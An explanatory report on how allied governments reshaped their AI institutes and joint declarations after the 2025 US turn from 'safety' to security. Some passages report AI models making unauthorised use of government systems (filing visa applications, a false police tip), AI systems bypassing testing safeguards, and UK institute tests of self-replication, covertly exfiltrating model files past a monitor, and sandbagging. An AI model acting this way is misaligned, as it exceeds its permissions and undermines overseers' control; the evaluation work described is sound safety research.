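# How Allied Governments Changed Their AI Institutes After the 2025 US Policy Reversal

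## The institutes before 2025 and how Washington's position moved

An AI institute is a government body that studies or tests advanced AI models. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. By the end of 2024, the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea had each opened an "AI Safety Institute". The European Union had created an AI Office, which does some of the same work but is also a regulator.

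In early 2025 the new US administration stopped framing AI policy around "AI safety" and spoke instead of innovation, security and American dominance. Every allied government with an AI institute then had to decide whether to change the institute's name, tasks and public language. It could stay close to Washington in the hope of keeping American cooperation, or move closer to Europe in case it lost that cooperation. The institutes risked losing funding and access to frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), most of which come from American companies.

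### What an institute does, and why developers can refuse it

The institutes test models, fund outside research, and coordinate among ministries and with foreign counterparts. Only the EU AI Office also enforces a law against the companies whose models it examines.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency to which the American institute (called CAISI since June 2025) belongs, describes the process in some detail in a May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The developer gives government evaluators a model that the public cannot yet use. Evaluators learn little when a model refuses a request, so they often get a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets them test what the model could do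 for someone who got around the safeguards, for example in breaking into computer systems or working on a biological weapon. Staff from other agencies may join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The developer then decides what to change, if anything. Evaluators may also examine the model again after release.

Most of this rests on voluntary access, which developers may withdraw because no law requires it. This weakness was visible early. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, eight major developers agreed to let the UK institute check their models before launch. A year later, Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, reported that the institute had had trouble getting access to those models. The American institute had no written agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic until August 2024. When the Canadian institute opened,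 a government bill to regulate AI had stalled in a parliamentary committee.

Companies have reasons to cooperate with AI institutes, but not with every one. Leading firms pressed the institutes to work together so that the firms would not have to submit models to each of them, according to Hemmadi. Melika Carroll of the Canadian AI company Cohere said that testing takes time and money for smaller firms, and that governments could reduce duplication by recognising one another's assessments. An institute outside the United States may gain shared results by cooperating with the American institute, but a developer that has already satisfied the Americans has less reason to open its model to a second government.

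### Six foundings in thirteen months

The British government launched the UK institute on 2 November 2023, making the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister presented the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. It tests models and does research, but it does not regulate or make policy, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted at the time. It began with four kinds of risk: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control.

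The United States announced its institute at the same Bletchley summit, days after President Biden's executive order on AI, and placed it in NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. The institute was to test models and help write guidelines, and it also had no regulatory power.

Japan followed on 14 February 2024, launching its AI Safety Institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency to examine methods for evaluating AI safety (Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Coordination is a large part of the institute's work, and Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants.

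Canada launched its AI institute on 12 November 2024 inside the federal innovation department. Its mandate covered testing and research funding, with part of the research running through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. At launch, officials had not decided which risks it would test for or whether it would ask to see models before release.

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. It evaluates models, does research, and coordinates with industry and foreign institutes, but is not a regulator.

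The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024, before the Canadian and Korean bodies were set up. The office sits in the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so it can require developers to cooperate, while the other five institutes depend on voluntary cooperation.

Governments intended the institutes to work together, and in November 2024 they launched a network of them in San Francisco. Two months later, the American institute came under a new administration.

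### Washington, January 2025 to October 2026

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The order had placed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026). The revocation ended those requirements but left in place the institute and the voluntary August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

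Three weeks later, on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance presented the new position to allied governments in person at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, citing the EU's laws on online services and data protection. Allies could easily address his complaint about vocabulary by changing an institute's name, but his complaint about law fell mainly on the European Union, which would have to reopen its own legislation to address it.

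The American institute changed on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, here US CAISI, and complained that "censorship and regulations" had long sheltered behind national security. The word "safety" occurs in the statement only as part of the old name. The task list runs as follows:

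- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition;
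- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and secure US dominance of international AI standards.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the new body as a continuation of the old institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and global competitiveness. The new body's list of tasks partly supports both views. It keeps the agreements with developers and the evaluations, but it does not name effects on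 society or loss of control, two of the four risks with which the UK institute began. The last task also set US CAISI against the kind of law that the EU AI Office exists to enforce, so the American member of a cooperative network now had instructions to resist some of the other members' governments.

US CAISI continued testing in the meantime, publishing an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and asked for comments on the secure use of AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then changed the politics. The company limited its release in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and this alarmed officials in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

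On 5 May 2026 US CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. That is a fair description of the White House but a less accurate one of the institute's evaluators, who can hardly have begun those 40 evaluations that spring.

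A month later, on 2 June, the president put early access into an executive order, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences or clearance for new models. Even so, Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) described it as a notable departure for this administration. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News'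 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order also shifted decision-making to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which lead the work and consult the Commerce Department, home of US CAISI, among others. An allied institute with excellent relations at US CAISI might therefore have only an indirect link to the people who decide. US CAISI itself had three heads in 2026, one of whom lasted only days. By November it had stopped publishing its research and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

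The new name followed an order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On the same day, the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord was voluntary, though the president called it "morally binding", and that its text left room for later legislation.

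Ten days later, on 9 October, the language became compulsory. Anthropic had told the government that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems. One had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, none of which the department processed, and another had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) pointed out that the task force had named no penalty or means of enforcement. Until it does, the requirement is more firmly worded than the September accord but may not have more effect.

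### What "close to Washington" and "hedging" look like

The US position moved at least twice in this period, away from safety policy between January and June 2025 and back toward government testing and oversight from May 2026. In the spring of 2025, aligning with Washington meant dropping the word "safety", staying off joint texts and speaking against regulation. By the autumn of 2026, it meant testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release and expecting prompt reports when something went wrong. An institute that had simply kept testing since 2023 would have looked out of step with the White House in spring 2025 but well aligned with it by autumn 2026.

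Parts of Washington's position did not change. The testing announcement of May 2026 and the June order are both about security, and neither contains the word "safety". The administration also still objected to licensing. It resumed much of the old practice without the old vocabulary, so an ally's wording and its actual work have to be judged separately, each against the American position at the time.

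A government's motives are hard to observe, and it may rename an institute for reasons of its own, so the two strategies are easier to recognise by outward signs.

| Sign | Staying close to Washington | Hedging toward Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Adopts "security" and "innovation" where the US has dropped "safety" | Keeps "safety" in the name, mandate or public language |
| Signatures | Declines joint texts that the US declines | Signs joint texts that the US refuses |
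| Partnerships | Builds its testing and research around US agencies | Adds agreements with the EU or European institutes |
| Legal powers | Relies on voluntary access | Gives itself a legal right to information or models |

A government can align with Washington and hedge against it in the same month. It might take "safety" out of its institute's name while signing a research agreement with a European partner, or keep the name and build its tests around American ones. Signing an agreement or renaming an institute takes little effort and is easy to reverse, whereas a statute takes years and binds companies as well as the government, so it is much stronger evidence of hedging. An agreement with an American developer is weak evidence of either, because any institute that wants to test frontier models needs one, and because the White House showed in autumn 2026 that it could influence which foreign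 governments received those models.

The European Union fits the table awkwardly because it cannot hedge by moving closer to the EU. Its response is better judged by whether the Commission applied the AI Act as written or softened it under American pressure.

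## What the governments signed together: summit declarations and the network's new name

Joint statements are the easiest of these signs to check because governments publish the wording and the signatories. Four statements between February 2025 and November 2026 show what the governments with AI institutes were willing to sign, and the United States signed only one. In the same period, the institutes changed the name and stated purpose of the network they had launched in San Francisco.

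### The Paris declaration of February 2025

Delegates from more than 100 countries met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Their declaration has six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and cooperation on governance. The practical steps were modest. Founding members launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to track the labour market.

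The declaration has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. The declaration does not mention AI institutes, the testing of frontier models or national security.

The official list of signatories, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, includes 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Canada, Japan and South Korea signed. Of the ten founding members of the network of AI institutes, only the United States and Britain did not. China also signed, so governments that signed were joining a very broad group, not siding specifically with Europe.

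The EU decided to endorse the text before the summit opened. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), all member states voted for the Commission to endorse it on the Union's behalf, in a written procedure that closed on the evening of 6 February. The Council treated the text as a non-binding instrument. Italy attached the only statement, reserving its decision on the public-interest platform until it had more details. Vice-President Vance gave his speech five days after the vote, so the EU's signature cannot have been a response to it, although some member states may already have known that Washington disliked the draft.

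### Britain's reasons for staying out

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, did not attend the summit and sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle. On 11 February a Downing Street spokesman said the government had refused to sign the declaration because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, he also said the text did not reflect British policy on opportunity and security, and that ministers were not worried about upsetting France.

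Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter of 24 July answering a question Lord Effingham had asked at question time in the House of Lords. Like the spokesman in February, she added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and on cybersecurity.

Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. "This isn't about the US," its spokesman said, adding that the decision was about Britain's "own national interest". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. DW, the German broadcaster, thought the British were less forthcoming about their reasons than the Americans.

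The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, suggested that the two governments had refused for opposite reasons. Britain found the statement too vague. The United States gave no official reason, but Vance's speech suggested that Washington feared the statement might encourage regulation. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentioned reports that American officials disliked some of its wording, including "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable".

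The text supports parts of the British case. It does not cover national security, and on governance the signatories mostly took note of work under way elsewhere. Britain also signed a separate agreement on sustainability, which it probably would not have done if it had simply borrowed the American objections. But the official reasons do not explain why the gaps in the text justified a refusal. Britain could have signed a non-binding text that it mostly agreed with and asked for more on security, and the eight other allied members of the network did not treat the same gaps as a reason to stay out. Britain also put "Security" in its own institute's name that month, which is about as consistent with a sincere preference for the subject as with a wish to please Washington.

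Britain's motive remains unclear, but the diplomatic effect was clearer, because Britain was the only American ally in the network to join the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. That day, the fact-checking charity Full Fact said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the decision would damage Britain's standing. A commentator in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* thought the two refusals were perhaps more significant than the declaration itself.

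### The complaint that Paris left safety out

Many people who worked on AI risk had a different complaint from Vance's, that the summit had too little to do with safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, said that discussion of risk had been "excised". Organisations that wanted to present company safety frameworks or new security threats had to arrange their own sessions in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks, was discussed in a back room. A second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, called the summit a setback for managing AI risk globally.

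Part of the disappointment was that the Paris declaration contains no "red lines", meaning levels of risk that would require an international response. Governments and companies had agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to define them in Paris, according to the broadcaster TVC News. Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

These complaints make the Paris signatures weaker evidence of hedging. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU signed a joint text that the United States refused, and the text kept the word "safe". But the people who cared most about safety thought it had almost no substance on the subject. Their complaint partly overlapped with the British government's stated objection that the text avoided hard questions about security. Signing did not commit a government's AI institute to any tests, and a government could think the text too weak and refuse to sign.

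### The network's two descriptions

Three months before Paris, the institutes themselves had written about safety far more directly. On 21 November 2024, the institutes and offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched their network with a mission statement, International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit and chose four areas of work.

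On 9 December 2025, Britain announced a new name and focus for the network in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, after a meeting in San Diego the week before. Because the release is not a new mission statement, the members have not necessarily disowned the phrases it omits. The two texts differ as follows.

| Point | Mission statement, November 2024 | Press release, December 2025 |
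|---|---|---|
| Name | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Purpose | A "new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" | Shared scientific methods for measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do |
| Risk | Members help governments and society understand the risks and suggest ways to reduce harm | No mention of risk or harm |
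| Work | Research, testing, guidance and inclusion, possibly with joint tests and shared results | Exchange of knowledge and agreement on best practice in evaluation |
| Expected benefit | Risks addressed, responsible innovation, wider access to AI's benefits | Public trust, which leads to adoption, jobs and business growth |
| Other countries | A promise to engage all regions and levels of development | No separate promise |
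| Coordinator | None named | Britain |
| Members | Ten | The same ten |

The word "safety" appears in the later text only as part of the old name. The trade news service MLex noted the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The official explanation was that the new focus reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

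By December 2025, "Network of AI Safety Institutes" no longer described the membership very well. Neither the British nor the American member called itself a safety institute, the EU's AI Office never had, and the French member is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. This explains the new name, but it hardly explains why the statement of purpose no longer mentions risk. The American member, part of a measurement agency, could also use the words "measurement" and "evaluation" without reopening the argument about safety. The British release does not present the change as a concession to Washington, though a government release would be unlikely to do so. But the new wording did not commit the United States to anything that conflicted with its own policy, and the country remained on the list of members.

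Britain, one of the two governments that had refused to sign the Paris declaration, was now coordinating a group in which eight of the ten members had signed it. The refusal may have hurt Britain's standing among the other institutes, but not enough to keep it from this role. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to make trust "the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the UK institute, promised to help partners develop rigorous and practical tests.

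### What the network went on doing

Between the network's launch and its change of name, members met in Vancouver and ran joint tests like those foreseen in the mission statement. The San Diego meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and brought in researchers and companies. The UK institute, AISI, summarised the San Diego meeting in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

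Much of what the members agreed on is basic scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before designing a test. They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, give estimates of uncertainty, and check records of the model's actions for signs that something went wrong. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its ordinary performance, because the two require different methods. Getting the best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, can mean trying many prompts and settings before concluding that a model cannot do something. Tests should also cover several languages and cultures, because safeguards may work less well in some languages.

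Another question the members left open was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Some outside evaluators work this way, but participants pointed out that many tests, such as those on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. In November 2024 the members had presented understanding risk as a central reason for their institutes' existence. A year later they were discussing whether a test needed a theory of risk. This broader idea of evaluation gives the change of vocabulary some technical content.

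The network met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, make results from different evaluators comparable, improve elicitation step by step, keep logs, and find faults in a test.

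Three members published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including their tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about methods, except for material that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking which decision their results might change. Members planned to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

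It is hard to tell whether the United States took an active part. The British accounts of San Diego and Seoul include it among the ten members, but neither has an attendance list, and none of the three papers came from US CAISI. Either way, the allied institutes were working from American methods, because the best-practice document builds on guidance from NIST, US CAISI's parent agency. The UK institute singled out that guidance as the most notable of the earlier publications.

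### New Delhi, February 2026

The next summit in the series, India's AI Impact Summit, produced the New Delhi Declaration, which the United States did sign, ending the division of February 2025 at least on paper. ThePrint (2026) listed the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU among the signatories, along with China and Russia. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, reported 88 countries and international organisations as of 21 February, and a few more joined later.

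The declaration is organised around seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Its principles are voluntary, according to *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE. EU delegations received a revised draft a week before the summit (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The draft opens with the idea that humanity as a whole should share AI's benefits, and the adopted text kept that theme.

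An administration that reportedly disliked the word "inclusive" in 2025 endorsed a declaration about sharing benefits fairly a year later, which makes its reported objections to the Paris vocabulary look less decisive. The occasion may have mattered more than the wording, since the Paris text came from a European host while Washington was attacking European regulation. The New Delhi declaration is little evidence of whether an ally was staying close to Washington or hedging, because the United States and almost everyone else signed it.

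### Two calls for control in autumn 2026

The texts of that autumn were much more specific, and they divided the allies in a new way. On 21 September 2026, a group of 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. They cited AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They wanted companies' safety protocols to include mandatory pre-deployment testing, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene governments when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

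This text is the closest of the four to the institutes' interests, because it calls for what voluntary access does not guarantee. Mark Carney signed for Canada and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The leaders of Australia, Kenya and Singapore, also members of the network, signed too. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States were not on the list of signatories that day, but it remained open to others.

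Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government published it under the title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but it has no direct connection with the Paris declaration of 2025. The governments and companies that signed it promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with special attention to loss of control and to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to maintain ways to shut down their models.

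The signatories also said the network of AI institutes, which they called by its new name, could make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. The network had already dropped "safety" from its name when a prominent joint text brought the word back in its title, but the two choices did not conflict.

The promises are weaker than the headings suggest. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so the institutes' voluntary access is roughly unchanged. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and reported the French safety group CeSIA's criticism that it lacks teeth. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and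 Meta did not.

The list of governments grew within a day. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The statement was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch list of 10 November has nine, with Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain added. It also seems to accompany a later version of the text, because the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want quick results, and the Canadian copy does not.

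Britain's own account is less clear. Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, joined the meeting and offered the UK institute's expertise, but it doesn't mention signing. The omission means little, because Downing Street issued the account about two hours before the Élysée posted the text. Another signatory government's published list is reasonable evidence that Britain and Japan signed, though a direct statement from London or Tokyo would be better.

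| Government | Paris declaration, Feb 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | Call for Control, Sept 2026 | Paris Call, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | No | Yes | No | Yes, on the Dutch list |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on the Dutch list |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, Commission president | No |

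For the two autumn texts, "no" means only that a government was absent from the lists of 21 September and 10 November.

Canada is the only government in the table that signed every text. Britain's position changed the most. It joined Washington in refusing to sign in 2025, then signed the Paris Call without Washington. This lends some support to the reasons Britain gave in 2025, since the Paris Call deals at length with security and evaluation, which Britain had said was missing. But signing had probably also become easier, because by November 2026 the White House was itself asking developers for early access and incident reports, and had sent a cabinet member to the discussion. Britain also had a different prime minister. Any of these could explain the change.

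### How much a signature can prove

A signature is good evidence of the position a government was willing to take publicly on a particular day. It is most informative when the text is specific and the United States has not signed, so Canada's signature on the Call for Control is stronger evidence than its signature on either summit declaration. A missing signature is also informative, but less so when the list stays open, because the government may just be slow to sign.

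Whether a government signed a declaration is poor evidence of what its AI institute does. Presidents and ministers sign these texts, and none of the four assigns a task or a budget to a named institute. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration and then took over coordinating the network. The EU is not among the signatories of the Paris Call, but developers owe the AI Office the same duties under the AI Act as before. South Korea signed neither of the autumn texts, but its institute still belonged to the network, which had just agreed on how to evaluate frontier models.

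The institutes write the network's publications, so these reflect their work more closely than the summit declarations do. But an institute can use the same questions, elicitation and scoring to test whether a model can help someone break into a computer system, regardless of whether it files the result under safety, security or measurement. A change in the work would show up instead in which risks an institute studies, how many people it assigns to them and which models it can access.

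## The British change from "safety" to "security" in its official documents

The British government was the first to remove "safety" from its institute's name, three days after it refused to sign the Paris declaration. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change". He and his department explained the new name in four documents over ten days, and the institute has since published enough research to check whether its work changed.

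### Four documents in ten days

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 in a speech that the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. His department put out a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February he gave Parliament a fuller explanation in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). That day he also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

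The government had settled on the name by 13 February. Axios (2025) reported the name that day, citing unnamed sources, and Kyle signed an agreement with Anthropic that already used it.

Some of what Kyle announced was new. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help the institute assess what frontier models can do in fields of science with both peaceful and military uses. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He said Britain could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies.

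He set aside bias and freedom of speech, but his wording varied. In Munich he described the institute's scientists as people who "are not looking into freedom of speech" and do not decide what counts as bias. The press release and the letter said that the institute "will not focus" on such issues. In the statement to Parliament, he said only that its work "doesn't centre on" them. That wording leaves room for some work on bias and implies that nothing had been dropped, while the press release reads like a new instruction.

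The two documents of 24 February also name two other places where the department dealt with bias: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly. The earlier press release did not mention any other work on bias. Meyer (2025) asked the government who would now watch for bias and had received no reply when he published *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

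The institute's website changed as well. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, a newsletter published on the day of the speech, quoted Politico's list of the changes. The institute had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models, removed mentions of the risks of "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure".

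Kyle kept chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the weakness of developers' safeguards on the institute's list of subjects, along with loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. In Munich he said that losing control of such systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten days later he told Parliament, in milder terms, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The press release does not mention loss of control, which probably explains some of the confusion that followed. Meyer, whose article first appeared the evening before the speech, wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok".

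The documents also differ on how new this was. According to the press release, the announcement was a "reset", and national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". The same release includes Kyle's promise that the work would not change. By 24 February, the official wording was that national security "will continue to be" a driving principle and that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

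### Was security always the focus?

"Always" is wrong as a description of the institute's official remit. When the UK government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In the founding paper, the government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early evaluations, and said that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Freedom of speech was not one of the paper's four evaluation priorities, so Kyle was rejecting a task there that the institute did not clearly have.

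He was more accurate about the research itself. The institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, has about 25 entries from the year before the change. Most concern tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards, evaluation tools and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting). One covers a study of whether people want AI to behave like a person. None has bias as its main subject. But a list of posts does not cover everything an institute does. By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts, and Meyer found that it had invited grant applications on subjects including social bias.

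The table compares the original remit with the February documents and with what the institute published afterwards.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Documents of February 2025 | Research since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | A priority | Central | Frequent tests |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Not a separate priority | New team | Tests of whether models help with crimes |
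| Safeguards | A priority | Kept | Attacks on every system tested |
| Loss of control | A priority | Kept, but absent from the press release | Tests, research on control, alignment grants |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Part of "societal impacts" | Not mentioned | Large studies |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts" | Set aside | No research area of its own |

### What the institute did under the new name

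The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias is not on the list. *Our Research Agenda* calls the institute the world's largest government team working on "AI safety and security research", so the old word was still in use three months after the change. It also says the institute had adjusted its programme over time in response to AI's abilities and risks, and to "government and international priorities". This account is more candid than Kyle's because it acknowledges that politics had some influence on the choice of research.

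Research on loss of control comes under autonomous systems. Researchers in this area study whether a model could get around the measures meant to contain it, and whether it would tend to try. They divide an ability such as self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, into smaller skills and build a test for each. In one test, a model has to smuggle out the files that make up an AI model while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

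The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. In early 2023, the best model succeeded in less than 5% of attempts at 11 self-replication tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The tasks were simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world, and models were still weak at the later steps, such as keeping a copy running. Researchers also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. They found no model openly reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, although models can sandbag when told to.

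The Alignment Project, which the institute launched in the summer of 2025, is the clearest case of safety work surviving the change. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. The project's *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems for applicants: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Both problems can arise without the involvement of criminals or hostile states. At the launch, the UK government quoted Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

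According to the UK government, *The Alignment Project* had more than £27 million for about 60 research projects by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but it now says on the project's page that a similar programme is unlikely that year and that other academic grants will follow.

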